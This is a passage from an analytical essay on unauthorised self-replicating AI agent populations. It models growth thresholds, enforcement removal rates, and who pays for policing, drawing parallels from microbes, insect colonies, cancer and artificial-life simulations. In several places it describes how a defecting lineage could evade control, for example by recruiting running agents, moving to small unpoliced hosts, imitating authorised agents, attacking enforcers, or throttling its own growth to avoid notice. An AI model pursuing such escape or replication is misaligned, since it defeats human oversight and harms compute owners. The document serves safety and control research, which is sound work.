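Enforcers could raise the ratio from 0.20 to 0.25 by removing 25% more agents in each period. They could also keep removals the same and reduce what each success yields by 20%, for instance by limiting how much computing a single account can buy.

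The threshold is just as sensitive in the other direction. If the 16 agents succeeded in 15% of attempts instead of 10%, it would fall from 463 to about 90. Nobody knows the collaboration gain for self-copying, either. OpenAI has published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can produce a working exploit for a known software flaw. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to those results and found gains between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model did. In the example, those gains give thresholds from about 1,800 down to about 90. They called the fits a consistency check, since many curves can pass through three points and the benchmark doesn't test whether agents can add more agents.

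### One defector below the threshold

The threshold suggests that a single defector is unlikely to grow into a larger group. The formula was derived for groups at least as large as the tested one, so applying it to one agent gives only a rough estimate. In the main example, a lone agent would succeed in about 0.8% of attempts, but it needs to succeed in 20% to replace itself. If it has a 20% chance of disappearing during each attempt, it has roughly a 4% chance of adding a second agent before it disappears, and two agents are not much safer than one.

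A lineage could still pass the threshold without growing to it one copy at a time. It could recruit agents that are already running, which Crawley and Tanaka count as an addition to the population. It could pay for its first thousand copies with honestly earned money, while nobody has a reason to remove it. Or the defection could start inside a large group. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a famous problem about the flow of fluids, while its published results on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents. The 10,000 agents were working on mathematics, so the run isn't evidence about whether they could have spread, but it shows that a developer can start more agents at once than the example's threshold requires. The proposal to increase group sizes gradually, testing at each step, is a sensible response.

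The threshold also helps enforcers, because they don't have to find every copy. If 1,000 agents are growing and the threshold is 463, removing 540 leaves 460, and the population then dwindles without further effort. The same effect appears in the mosquito model of *Tipping the Balance* (2026), where females take longer to find a mate when there are few males. This gives the population a threshold and makes it easier to control than one whose members find mates instantly. But once a single agent working alone succeeds often enough to replace itself, the threshold disappears, and one survivor can restart the lineage.

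*Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves that the total number of unauthorised copies can keep growing even when every unauthorised lineage is on course to die out, if an expanding authorised population keeps producing new lineages. For example, if the majority's agents accidentally produce 100 defectors a month and enforcement shrinks the existing stock by 20% a month, the stock settles at about 500 copies. If the majority doubles in size and has twice as many accidents, the stock doubles too. A restrained majority may reduce the number of defectors more by preventing accidents than by removing defectors afterwards.

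### Losses and resources that change with size

Two of the constants in this model would probably change as a lineage grew. One is the fraction of agents lost in each period, which could rise with size because bigger groups attract more attention. Even a small rise could matter. In the main example, each doubling of the population raises the chance of success by about two percentage points. If each doubling also raises the loss ratio by more than two points, growing never helps, and a group that shrinks at 16 agents shrinks at every size.

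The loss rate could also fall as the lineage grows, because a team with fixed capacity removes a smaller fraction of a larger population. An overwhelmed team therefore makes the threshold easier to cross and growth beyond it faster. Which effect is larger depends on whether enforcers can add capacity as quickly as the lineage adds copies. Automated removal could keep up, since defenders can also run more software, but a process that needs a person or a court order for each machine probably could not.

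The model also holds the yield of a success constant, which assumes unlimited resources. Suppose instead that there is room for only 20,000 unauthorised agents, and that the yield falls in proportion to the room already taken. With the other numbers unchanged, a group needs about 570 agents to start growing, and it stops growing at about 4,800. If there is room for only 10,000, no group can grow, whatever its size. Securing idle machines can therefore be enough to prevent a takeoff, as in the models without enforcement.

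The benefit of adding more collaborating agents may level off. Crawley and Tanaka tried a version in which a bottleneck, such as one coordinator who has to read every report, means the benefit rises little beyond a few thousand agents. The threshold moved only slightly, to about 550. But the chance of success in this version never exceeds about 23%, so at a loss ratio of 0.25 every population declines, whatever its size. In another version, agents in large groups get in one another's way, and growth is possible only between about 760 and 2,610 agents. A group could easily escape the upper limit if it could split into independent teams.

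These variants make it much more credible that a threshold exists than that it has any particular value. They also favour the enforcers more than the main example does. Under realistic limits on resources and coordination, the replicator population tends to stop growing eventually, and moderately higher losses can then make it shrink.

### Who pays for enforcement

All of these calculations take the removal rate as given, but someone has to carry out the removals, and the computers belong to many organisations. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), when an agent population spreads across organisations and no body has authority over all of them, no party can enforce a shutdown everywhere. A company can limit the number, resources and total spending of its own agents, but not those of other organisations' agents.

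Suppose a hosting company could save the whole industry $20,000 a month by spending $5,000 a month on tracing defectors. If the savings are spread in proportion to size, a company with 1% of the market gets back $200 and does better by leaving the work to others. If every company is in this position, nobody does the tracing, even though the industry would gain a net $15,000 a month. A company with 30% of the market gets back $6,000, so it would pay for the tracing by itself.

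Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe the same problem among people who punish defectors. One could punish those who never punish, but this also leaves the punisher worse off, so people are again tempted not to do it. They note that even when punishing brings a private gain, punishers may spread at first but can't become more than moderately common.

Evolution has nevertheless produced policing many times, for instance in insect colonies whose workers destroy one another's eggs. In *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, Frank (1995) asked why parasitic replicators did not break up the earliest cells by taking benefits without contributing. In his theory, group members use some of their resources to suppress competition within the group, which makes shares fairer and the group more productive.

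In a simple version of the model, members can compete for a larger share of what the group produces, but competing reduces the total. Let r be their relatedness, which runs from 0 for random members of the population to 1 for identical copies, and let c be the amount each unit of policing takes from the member doing it. Without policing, selection increases competition until the group achieves only a fraction r of its potential. Policing can then spread from low levels when c is less than 1 − r, provided r is above zero. It spreads more readily among distant relatives because there is more competition to suppress. At a relatedness of 0.1, an unpoliced group reaches 10% of its potential, and policing can spread even when c is 0.8. At a relatedness of 0.9, an unpoliced group reaches 90%, and policing can spread only when c is below 0.1.

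The parallel with AI is loose because companies don't inherit their security budgets. Still, copies of one model under one owner resemble close relatives and may restrain themselves without any policing. Agents owned by rival companies have little reason to restrain themselves, so enforcement can help most among them.

Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, then let some members be stronger than others and found that members contribute unequally to policing. Hosts in the hosting example also differ in size. If a few companies own much of the world's compute, they may find it worthwhile to police it while hundreds of small hosts contribute nothing. A defector would then do best on the small hosts.

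### Cheaper when more join

Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, proposed a solution to the free-rider problem. In their model, people find out who else is willing to punish before they act. In earlier models, punishers acted alone and automatically, which is disastrous for them when they are few.

Groups of 18 form at random and stay together for 25 rounds on average. At the start, punishers give up some of their payoff to signal that they are prepared to punish. If enough others signal too, they cooperate and punish anyone who doesn't cooperate. If too few signal, they do nothing further and lose only the payoff they gave up to signal. That loss has to be large enough that no one benefits from signaling and then leaving the punishing to others.

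Each punisher loses much less when more punishers take part. If one punisher acting alone would lose k in payoff, then n punishers lose k/n² each in the main version of the model. Four punishers lose a sixteenth of k each, so together they lose a quarter of what a lone punisher would. When Boyd, Gintis and Bowles instead kept the total loss the same however many joined, punishment could persist only if punishers were already much more common.

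Rare punishers still fail in randomly formed groups because they keep giving up resources to signal and almost never find enough partners. A population without punishers therefore stays that way. But punishers who need up to three partners can spread when rare if group members are slightly related (0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging bands) and cooperation yields four times what cooperators give up. Under these conditions, four punishers in a group of 18 are enough to secure about two-thirds of the possible gains. If cooperation yields only twice what cooperators give up, these punishers cannot spread when rare.

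Free riders don't destroy the arrangement either. Suppose some people cooperate whenever they expect punishment but never help to punish. These free riders do better than people who cooperate only after being punished, and replace them. The number of punishers hardly changes, because when a group has exactly the minimum of four willing punishers, anyone who quits avoids the burden of punishing but loses the benefits of cooperation.

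Enforcement against software may well get easier in this way, because once one company has worked out how to recognise a defector's copies, others can use the same method with little extra work. Joint action is also more effective, because a lineage that only one host blocks may just move to a competitor. But coordination takes time. If the lineage doubles every month, spending two months finding partners leaves four times as many copies to remove, and the effort saved on each removal has to make up for that.

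The model also assumes that a heavily outnumbered target can't do much harm to its punishers. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) found that the result fails without this assumption. If a defector could attack the networks of companies that block it, small companies would have good reason not to be the first to block it.

A more important difference is that most models of punishment rely on deterrence. In Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model, people start cooperating after being punished. Shutting down some copies of a program that copies itself whenever it can won't deter the others. Only removal works against such a lineage, so the arithmetic of removal rates and delays applies. Deterrence can work on people such as a developer who might release the program or a host that might rent it a server without asking questions, but only if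 they believe they will be caught.

Enforcement can deter hosts even if they don't expect to be caught every time. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) found that punishing only some free riders, some of the time, limits the burden of punishment as groups grow. If a host earns $1,000 a month from a suspicious customer and would lose $50,000 if caught, a monthly chance of detection above 2% makes honesty more profitable on average.

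Mistakes in detection weaken the incentive to be safe. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models AI developers who choose whether to make safe products and users who can pay for reports about them. A good report is correct with probability q. If all users rely on good reports, the model's payoffs imply that safety is worthwhile to a developer only if it costs less than 2q − 1 times the benefit of being adopted. Safety must therefore cost less than 80% of that benefit when reports are right 90% of the time, and less than 20% when they are right 60% of the time. In the paper's simulations, cooperation collapsed when reports were too unreliable or too expensive.

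The same payoffs also create a free-rider problem. When every developer is safe, a user who trusts everybody does better than one who pays for reports, so successful monitoring removes the reason to pay for it. Similarly, if people hadn't seen a defector for years, they might cut back their search, and the detection delay would grow without anyone measuring it.

How much of this describes real institutions is disputed. Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, accepted that costly punishment, in which people punish others at a loss to themselves, raises cooperation in laboratory games, but argued that neither ethnography nor the history of shared resources supports the claim that it sustains cooperation outside the laboratory. If Guala is right, a restrained majority shouldn't rely on volunteers to punish violators. It would need to pay people to enforce restraint, or build the checks into services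 that companies already have reason to buy.

### Punishment can protect almost any rule

Boyd and Richerson (1992) argue in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* that punishment can sustain bad rules as easily as good ones. If the penalty for breaking a rule is worse than the burden of following it, people follow it, whether or not it benefits anyone. The rule lasts if people who fail to punish violators are also punished.

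If a limit of ten copies costs each operator $100 a month in lost business, and breaking the limit brings a penalty of $150, operators will observe it. They would also observe a rule requiring at least a thousand copies if obeying it cost $100 and disobeying it brought the same penalty. Investors could unintentionally impose a similar rule by abandoning any company with fewer agents than its rivals. Once most companies were copying freely, this pressure could be as stable as the restraint it replaced, and an operator who returned to the old limit alone would be penalized.

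## Experiments and observations on living populations

Growth models take the defector's growth and removal rates as inputs, but in living populations the competition sets both. Biologists can also repeat a contest to see whether it ends the same way. They usually call the unrestrained type a "cheater". Without any agreement or choice, a restrained bacterium or virus grows more slowly than some of its mutants could, or makes a substance that its neighbours also use.

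### Keeping the damage local

Benjamin Kerr and colleagues published an influential test in 2006. They grew the gut bacterium *E. coli* with T4, a virus that kills it, across a large network of small wells. The bacteria served as the shared pasture, since the virus can multiply only by infecting them. Migrants travelled only between neighbouring wells in some networks, and between any two wells in others. "Prudent" viruses, which are more productive when alone, came to dominate the networks with local migration. Unrestricted migration produced "rapacious" viruses, which displace prudent ones when both compete for the same bacteria.

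A rapacious virus outcompetes a prudent one in the same well and then runs out of bacteria. If its offspring can reach only neighbouring wells, they often arrive where their relatives have already killed the bacteria. *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of theory and tests, calls this "self-shading" and reports a consensus among theorists that restricted movement favours milder parasites.

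Nahum, Harding and Kerr found in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community* that local migration alone is not enough for restraint to evolve. They used three strains of *E. coli*. One makes toxins that kill a second, sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrows a third, which resists the toxins, and the resistant strain outgrows the toxin maker. They tracked the resistant strain because resistance slows its growth and further mutations could speed it up again. Every 12 hours for 18 days, they diluted the bacteria in each well into fresh food, and a robot gave each well a one-in-three chance of receiving migrants from another well. They then competed the evolved resistant bacteria against their ancestor.

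The resistant bacteria remained the weakest competitors when all three strains were present and migration was local. They became better competitors when migrants could come from any well, and also when migration was local but no other strain was present, because a fast grower faced no penalty for using up its surroundings. In the full community, a fast-growing patch of resistant bacteria displaces the toxin makers around it and then borders the sensitive strain, which outgrows it. Simulations supported this explanation but also showed that part of the effect came from the patches themselves, which slow the spread of any fast mutant. The experiment had only five populations per treatment.

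For AI agents, the internet resembles the treatment with unrestricted migration. A program that has used up one provider's spare capacity can immediately try another provider on a different continent. Separate networks, accounts and credentials would bring conditions closer to local migration, but they would favour restraint only if a lineage that exhausted its own network could not move to another.

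Even then, restraint may be an advantage only after a fast type has taken most of the available resources. Phage lambda is a virus that can either kill its host or lie dormant inside it. *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies* describes epidemics of this virus in well-mixed cultures. More virulent strains gained ground while uninfected bacteria were abundant, but dormant strains did better as infection became common. A defector that finds a large stock of unclaimed compute would be in a similar position to a virulent strain early in such an epidemic.

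Barriers between groups protect restraint only if the groups also disperse and start again often enough that selfish mutants don't have time to take over from within, according to *Challenges in predicting the evolutionary maintenance of a phage transgene*. The model in *Metapopulation heterogeneities in host mobility, productivity, and immunocompetency always increase virulence* shows that differences between local host populations, such as how many hosts each can support, favour more virulent pathogens. The wells on a laboratory plate are nearly identical, while computer networks differ enormously in size and security, so the experiments probably make restraint look easier to protect than it would be on those networks.

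### Fast and wasteful against slow and efficient

Yeast can break down glucose quickly and get little energy from each molecule, or slowly and get much more. In 2006 a team led by Craig MacLean set up competitions between yeast strains that differed only in this trait. The fast strain was the cheater because it took a larger share of the sugar and reduced the population's total growth. Either one strain excluded the other or both persisted, depending on how food and cells were distributed in space and time. Innovations Report's *Survival of the selfless* quotes MacLean calling a cooperative group's resistance to invasion "unexpected".

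Both strains can persist even in a well-mixed population, where no barriers protect the efficient one. MacLean, in *The tragedy of the commons in microbial populations*, attributes this to biochemical drawbacks of fast metabolism that change with population density, so each strain does better when it is rare. Gudelj, Weitz and colleagues (2010), in *An integrative approach to understanding microbial diversity*, describe a model that reproduced the result by assuming an intermediate product of sugar breakdown becomes toxic as it builds up. Similarly, an AI lineage could spread easily while rare but stall well short of dominance if its copies bid up the price of the compute they all need.

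That depends on faster growth being less efficient, which isn't always the case. Gudelj and colleagues also report on *E. coli* that evolved for 20,000 generations on glucose. Overall, strains that grew faster also got more growth out of each unit of glucose. An AI defector could likewise run the same efficient software as the majority and differ only in how often it starts new copies.

Private resources remove the advantage of speed more reliably. In *Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes*, McCully, Yao and colleagues (2023) enclosed bacteria in tiny droplets of food, each surrounded by a shell of oil. They could make about 48 million occupied droplets in four hours, nearly all containing a single cell. In a shared flask, a fast strain eats most of the sugar before a slow one can. In a droplet, each cell's descendants get all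 the sugar, so their final number depends on how many cells they can make from it. If a fast strain makes 60 cells per droplet and a slow one makes 100, a population that starts with equal numbers of each ends up with five-eighths of its cells from the slow strain, however long that strain takes to grow.

McCully and colleagues found that droplets favoured a slower, more efficient strain. When they put bacteria from human stool into droplets, one species that is hard to grow in the laboratory rose from 0.8% of the community to nearly 18%. The droplets correspond to the fenced fields in the village example, except that the bacteria cannot leave. A fixed compute budget for each owner would have a similar effect on agents, as long as agents could not use one another's budgets.

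### Defectors that depend on the majority

Some cheaters ruin the population they live on. When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starves, its cells gather in groups of tens of thousands. As *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* explains, a small minority become hardy spores, and the rest die or remain ordinary cells. Certain mutants make few spores by themselves but more than their share in a mixed group.

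In a study published in 2003, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer followed mixtures of such mutants and normal bacteria through repeated cycles of starvation and regrowth. They saw four outcomes. Some cheaters persisted at high frequency and did little harm, while others persisted after a severe disruption of the whole population. In other mixtures, either the cheaters died out and the normal bacteria survived, or all the bacteria died.

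Cheaters can outcompete cooperators until the whole group collapses. Suppose cheaters start at 1% of the population, leave twice as many spores per cell as cooperators, and reduce the group's total output in proportion to their share. The ratio of cheaters to cooperators then doubles every cycle, even as total output falls. After seven cycles, cheaters make up 56% of the population and the group produces 44% of its normal number of spores. After 13 cycles, they make up 99% and production has dropped to about 1%, which may be too few spores for the group to survive the next famine.

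Competition can also produce cheaters in a group that started without any. In *Evolution of cooperation and conflict in experimental bacterial populations* (Rainey and Rainey, 2003), bacteria made a glue that held them together in a mat at the surface of the liquid, where there is oxygen. Mutants that made no glue grew faster inside the mat and weakened it. Whether a cooperator outgrows its rivals can depend on whether they share the benefit. *Evolutionary principles and synthetic biology* compares an ordinary virus with an engineered one that makes an enzyme for stripping a protective coat off bacteria. The engineered virus multiplied more than the ordinary one when the two grew separately, but less when they grew together, because the ordinary virus could use the enzyme without making it.

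These cheaters can't survive without others to exploit. An AI lineage that lives on stolen accounts similarly depends on customers who pay their bills and companies that keep the servers running. It could destroy that support by spreading too far, though its victims would still be harmed. A lineage that earns its own money and runs a freely downloadable model would not have this weakness.

Bacteria also have defences against cheaters. According to *The Limits of Our Explanation*, *Myxococcus* cooperators that lived with cheaters in the laboratory for a long time evolved a way to suppress them, probably by releasing an inhibitor. Another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, releases cyanide, which its cooperators can break down but its cheaters cannot. This defence works without searching for cheaters because all the cells are exposed to the cyanide. A network that refused to connect any program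 without a valid credential would work on the same principle, although a program can steal a credential more easily than a bacterium can acquire a missing enzyme.

Variety among cooperators can also help protect them from cheaters. *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance and limits effects* reports that some cheaters can exploit the strain they came from but not cooperators that evolved separately. If most of the world's agents ran on one model, a defector descended from that model might be able to exploit weaknesses they all share. A more varied majority would limit how far any one attack method could spread.

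However, the majority may not need to eliminate every cheater. *A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* describes conditions in which yeast populations grew best when they contained both types, partly because yeast uses sugar less efficiently when sugar is plentiful.

### Policing in insect colonies

In a honeybee colony the queen lays nearly all the eggs, but workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. A worker is more closely related to her own sons than to the queen's, so natural selection can favour workers that lay. If every worker laid eggs, none would feed the young and the colony would die.

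Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate how many workers should lay if nothing stops them. In a large colony where workers have relatedness r to one another, the fraction is

(1 − r) / (1 + r)

| Males the queen mates with | Relatedness among workers | Predicted share of workers laying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 54% |

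Honeybee queens mate with about ten males, so more than half of the workers would be expected to lay eggs. In a colony with a queen, only 0.01% to 0.1% do, because other workers find the eggs and eat them. When a colony loses its queen, this policing stops and about 40% of workers lay. *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared nine wasp species and the honeybee, and found that fewer workers tried to lay where nestmates killed a larger share of workers' eggs.

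In colonies with a queen, more workers lay eggs in species whose workers are closely related, because policing there is less effective. This also fits the theory of policing described earlier, in which distant relatives have more competition to suppress. In colonies without a queen, the pattern reverses, and closely related workers restrain themselves more.

Ten species is a small sample, and a colony that loses its queen changes in other ways too. Biologists also disagree about why workers police each other. One explanation is that workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that researchers had neglected another explanation, that workers that lay eggs make the whole colony less productive. Ratnieks and Wenseleers point to a later comparison of 90 species, in which workers' sons made up 0.14% of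 adult males where relatedness favoured policing and 14% where it did not, though they accept that much of the variation remains unexplained. The productivity explanation applies better to AI because it does not depend on relatedness, and companies that share a network can all lose from congestion and theft.

Worker bees destroy eggs laid by other workers but usually leave the workers that laid them unharmed. Restraint evolved over many generations because a worker that lays eggs does less work and gets almost no sons in return. With software, any such deterrence would have to affect the people who build the programs. They would gain nothing if defenders removed the copies before they earned anything.

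Honeybee workers use food to control which larvae become queens. Larvae can grow into queens only in special large cells where workers feed them royal jelly, and about 0.01% do. In the stingless bee *Melipona*, future queens and workers grow in identical closed cells, so workers cannot control the outcome by rationing food. Up to 20% of the females develop into queens, and workers then kill the excess. Both methods protect the colony, but raising queens only to kill them wastes a great deal of labour. If the comparison holds for AI agents, limiting who can obtain compute would save much of the effort of hunting for copies later.

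Policing also selects for evasion. Some Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that other workers fail to destroy, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen, where policing has stopped. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen that polices them. In one stingless bee, 0.6% of the larvae in worker-sized cells become dwarf queens. Dwarf queens make up 86% of the queens that the colonies rear but only 22% of those that go on to head a colony. An AI defector could similarly imitate authorised agents, move to unpoliced hosts, or attack the enforcers. Many insect species have kept worker reproduction low despite such evasion, but they had millions of years to adjust.

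### Cancer

A human body has about 30 trillion cells, nearly all of which divide only when the body needs more. Cancer starts when one cell lineage starts dividing without these limits. An Infection Control Today article on bacterial policing compares cancer cells with cheaters that multiply at the expense of the larger organism. Cancer is the closest biological parallel to a lone unrestrained replicator because it begins with one cell among trillions.

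The body has several ways to stop a cell from multiplying unchecked. Healthy cells generally stop dividing when crowded. If a cell's DNA is damaged, tumour suppressor genes such as the one for the protein p53 can halt division for repairs or trigger apoptosis, in which the cell destroys itself. Immune cells kill some of the abnormal cells that remain. People who take drugs to suppress their immune system after an organ transplant have roughly twice the usual risk of cancer. Much of the increase is in cancers that viruses cause, which suggests that controls inside the cell do more than the immune system to prevent other kinds.

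Most human cells also carry a crude copy counter. The protective caps on their chromosomes shorten with each division, and in the laboratory the cells stop dividing after about 50 rounds. Fifty uninterrupted doublings would still turn one cell into about a quadrillion, more than 30 times as many as the body contains. The counter restrains tumours because they lose many cells as they grow and use up divisions replacing them. Most cancers have to switch on an enzyme that rebuilds the caps. A rule that let every AI agent make copies for fifty generations would be useless without a limit on the total number of agents.

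The controls fail fairly often. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in five develops cancer during their lifetime and about one in ten dies of it. One case per five people is one per 150 trillion cells, even before counting replacement cells. Any given cell is therefore very unlikely to cause cancer, but the body has so many cells that its overall risk is substantial.

Cancer gets past several independent controls by breaking them one at a time. Suppose two checks each fail once in a million cell divisions. Both would fail in the same division only once in a trillion. But if the first failure lets a cell grow into a million descendants, about one of them will lose the second check in the next round of division. If a partly unrestrained lineage can grow unnoticed, layers of defence therefore protect much less than their combined failure rate suggests. For AI, this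 is a reason to investigate agents that exceed a small limit even when the other safeguards still hold.

Cooperation among cells has evolved several times. In 2015, Athena Aktipis and colleagues surveyed published reports of cancer-like growths across multicellular life. They identified five things that cells in a body must do: limit their own multiplication, die when necessary, divide labour, share resources and maintain their common environment. Cancer breaks down all five. In every form of multicellular life, they found disorganised masses of cells that had lost their division of labour. Because biologists have studied some species much more than others, the survey shows that the problem is widespread but not how common it is in each group.

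Elephants have many times more cells than people but appear to die of cancer less often, possibly because they have about 20 copies of the p53 gene where humans have one. Damaged elephant cells self-destruct more readily than human ones. Evolution seems to have strengthened defenses against cancer as the number of cells that could become cancerous grew. A self-limiting majority of AI agents would have to strengthen its defenses against unrestrained replicators deliberately as the number of agents that could become one grew.

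A tumour normally dies with the body it kills, so cancer lineages rarely last long enough to adapt to new hosts. But some cancers are contagious. Tasmanian devils pass on a facial cancer by biting one another, and it has greatly reduced their numbers since the 1990s. A venereal cancer that began in one dog thousands of years ago is still spreading among dogs. An AI defector that can copy itself to another owner's machines resembles these contagious cancers more than ordinary ones.

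### Foresight and common fate

Unlike cells and viruses, people and capable AI agents can to some degree anticipate problems, negotiate and inspect one another's code, which gives the restrained majority more defenses against a defector. Owners can divide their networks before a defector appears, agree on who will respond, and compare a running program with the version they approved. That comparison could miss a defector that runs approved software with different instructions.

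The defector may have foresight too. A rapacious virus uses up the hosts in its well because it cannot anticipate the shortage. An AI lineage could slow down before it ruined its hosts, or keep to the common limit until it had enough money and machines to survive a response. The collapses in *Myxococcus* would then be a poor basis for predicting what would happen to it, and observers could infer little about its intentions from its early growth rate.

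Another difference is that healthy cells in a body share a common fate, while competing AI companies do not. The cells normally share nearly all their genes and can leave descendants only through the body's reproductive cells. Over hundreds of millions of years, bodies that controlled their cells poorly left fewer offspring. Some AI companies, by contrast, might gain from a defector that damages their rivals.

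Restraint in Kerr's networks also depended on rapacious viruses wiping out their hosts in some wells while prudent viruses survived in others. If the world's computer networks are separate enough, a few could collapse and the operators of the rest could learn from it. But if they are so connected that they act as a single well, a lineage that overruns them leaves no restrained population to take its place.

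## Simulations with self-copying programs and language-model agents

Bacteria and viruses can compete for thousands of generations, but they can't write code, bargain or vote. Researchers have built simulations in which programs or AI agents do some of these things, and can rerun the same contest with one rule changed. Some simulations have tiny programs that copy themselves and others have language-model agents that make and break agreements, but hardly any include both self-copying and agreements.

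### Copiers in a shared memory

In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer populated by small programs. Ray wrote the first program, an 80-instruction "ancestor" that copied itself into free memory. Its descendants competed for memory and processor time, and random errors altered some of them. When memory filled up, the system deleted programs, usually the oldest first.

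*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how these programs diversified into parasites and symbiotic partners. A typical parasite had about 45 instructions. It lacked copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Ray reported that parasites spread while hosts were common and declined as hosts became rare. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and new parasites got around it. Other hosts captured the processor time of parasites that ran their code.

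The self-copying programs in Tierra did not search for parasites. Resistance spread because resistant hosts left more copies, and it lasted only until a parasite got past it. The ancestor program copied itself without restraint, but it did not stay dominant because its own altered descendants exploited it. An AI lineage that let every copy use its accounts and tools could have the same problem if some copies stopped contributing.

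Unlike Ray's simulation, which started with a working copier, *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each consisting of 64 random bytes. In every round, or epoch, the computer joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as a single program and then separated them. The programming language has commands for moving bytes, so a running program can overwrite its partner. Nobody scored the programs or chose which ones to keep. In 40% of 1,000 runs, copiers took over the soup within 16,000 epochs.

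A program in this language needs only a few instructions to copy itself. No copier emerged in experiments with SUBLEQ, a language in which the shortest handwritten copiers are much longer. An AI agent resembles the SUBLEQ case because it must obtain a server, a model and a budget before it has a working copy. An unrestrained AI lineage is much more likely to start when an agent that can already launch copies loses its limit than to emerge from random code.

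A copier doesn't always take over once it appears. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector for individual copiers in *BFF* and used it to observe some that died out while still rare. They also found that the soup took about 5 million programs on average to produce its first copier, while drawing programs at random took only about 450,000 if half of the bytes were commands. But copiers drawn at random are isolated, and they can spread only where programs interact.

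Knierim and colleagues then had the computer cancel any interaction that combined pieces of code beyond a set level of complexity. Copiers still appeared, but they no longer took over. The rule applied to every program, so it worked without identifying the copiers. A cloud provider could similarly limit how many agents any account can start, without knowing which accounts belong to a defector. But the simulated rule had no exceptions because the researchers controlled the only computer.

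Copying errors are another barrier in these worlds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that when researchers seeded an earlier system, Coreworld, with a fairly complex copier, such errors eventually drove the copier extinct. An AI lineage wouldn't have this weakness, because computers normally copy a model's weights exactly.

### Theft that starves the thief

*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) added an energy budget and a way for programs to steal energy. Its soup holds 16,384 programs, each with 32 random bytes of machine code for the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. In every epoch, each program receives 24 units of energy and meets a partner. The two share 64 bytes of memory that both can read and overwrite. Each instruction uses one unit, and the program with more energy is more likely to run the next instruction. A program with 30 units has a 75% chance against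 a partner with 10. Programs keep unused energy for later epochs, up to 255 units.

Programs have no built-in command for reproduction. A program has to evolve code that copies itself over its partner, and an efficient copier needs 11 bytes. A program can also evolve to use an instruction called STEAL, which takes energy from the partner but loses 20% of it in the transfer.

The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by stealing but both do worse if both steal. If a theft takes 10 units and copying uses 11, a program's energy changes as follows in one encounter:

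| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program doesn't steal | +13 | +3 |
| Program steals | +21 | +11 |

Stealing stayed rare in the evolved populations, even though it brings 8 extra units whatever the partner does. Standard theory predicts that thieves will take over when partners meet at random and can't remember one another.

Part of the explanation is that a thief destroys energy that it needs for copying. Two programs without savings start an encounter with 48 units between them. If the thief steals an amount δ with every byte it writes, each byte uses up 1 unit for the instruction and 0.2 × δ in losses. The thief therefore runs out of energy before it finishes copying if

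48 < 11 × (1 + 0.2 × δ)

which is true when δ is above about 17. At 16 units per theft, copying uses 46.2 units and just succeeds. At 32, it would need 81.4 units, so the energy runs out after six bytes and leaves a useless mixture of both programs. The calculation favours the thief, because it assumes that the partner runs no instructions in the meantime.

Jha and colleagues switched off random mutation to check that it wasn't simply destroying thieves. They placed working copiers in 1% of a random soup and independently placed the STEAL instruction in 1%. Copiers that didn't steal came to dominate, and thieves remained below 20% of the population. Thieves did much worse when each theft took 32 units than when it took 16, as the formula predicts.

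Nearly all of the soup was random code that couldn't copy itself, so the programs were competing to fill an almost empty world. The test therefore doesn't show whether thieves could invade an established population of working cooperators. A stable minority approaching 20% would also be a serious problem in a real computer network.

A second experiment fits the starvation explanation poorly. Jha and colleagues made STEAL easier to evolve and varied its efficiency and the amount it takes. According to the formula, a thief starves if it takes more than about 4.5 units per theft at 25% efficiency, or more than about 67 at 95%, so thieves should do much better when theft is efficient. They averaged 21% of the population at 25% efficiency and 20% at 95%. They also averaged 30% when each theft took 64 units but only 11% when it took 4. Jha and colleagues concluded that waste alone doesn't suppress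 theft, and that programs' ability to evolve new ways of copying also matters.

They explored this in a simpler model where agents always cooperate or always defect, and the one with more energy is more likely to copy itself over the other. If the model compares their energy after the encounter, defectors benefit from what they have just taken, and they take over. If it compares their energy from before the encounter, the gain comes too late to help defectors in that contest, and cooperators take over even though the payoffs are the same. The computing equivalent is how soon a thief can use a stolen account to run copies. A provider that made new customers wait a day before renting many servers would have some time to notice the theft.

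The result also depends on other rules. When some places supplied more energy than others, populations whose programs interacted with random partners declined into simple copiers with little energy, while populations whose programs interacted only with neighbours did better. In a variant where the richer program always ran first, stealing spread through a large part of the population. When programs had to earn most of their surplus energy by adding numbers, they evolved to do so, and stealing rose temporarily before becoming rare.

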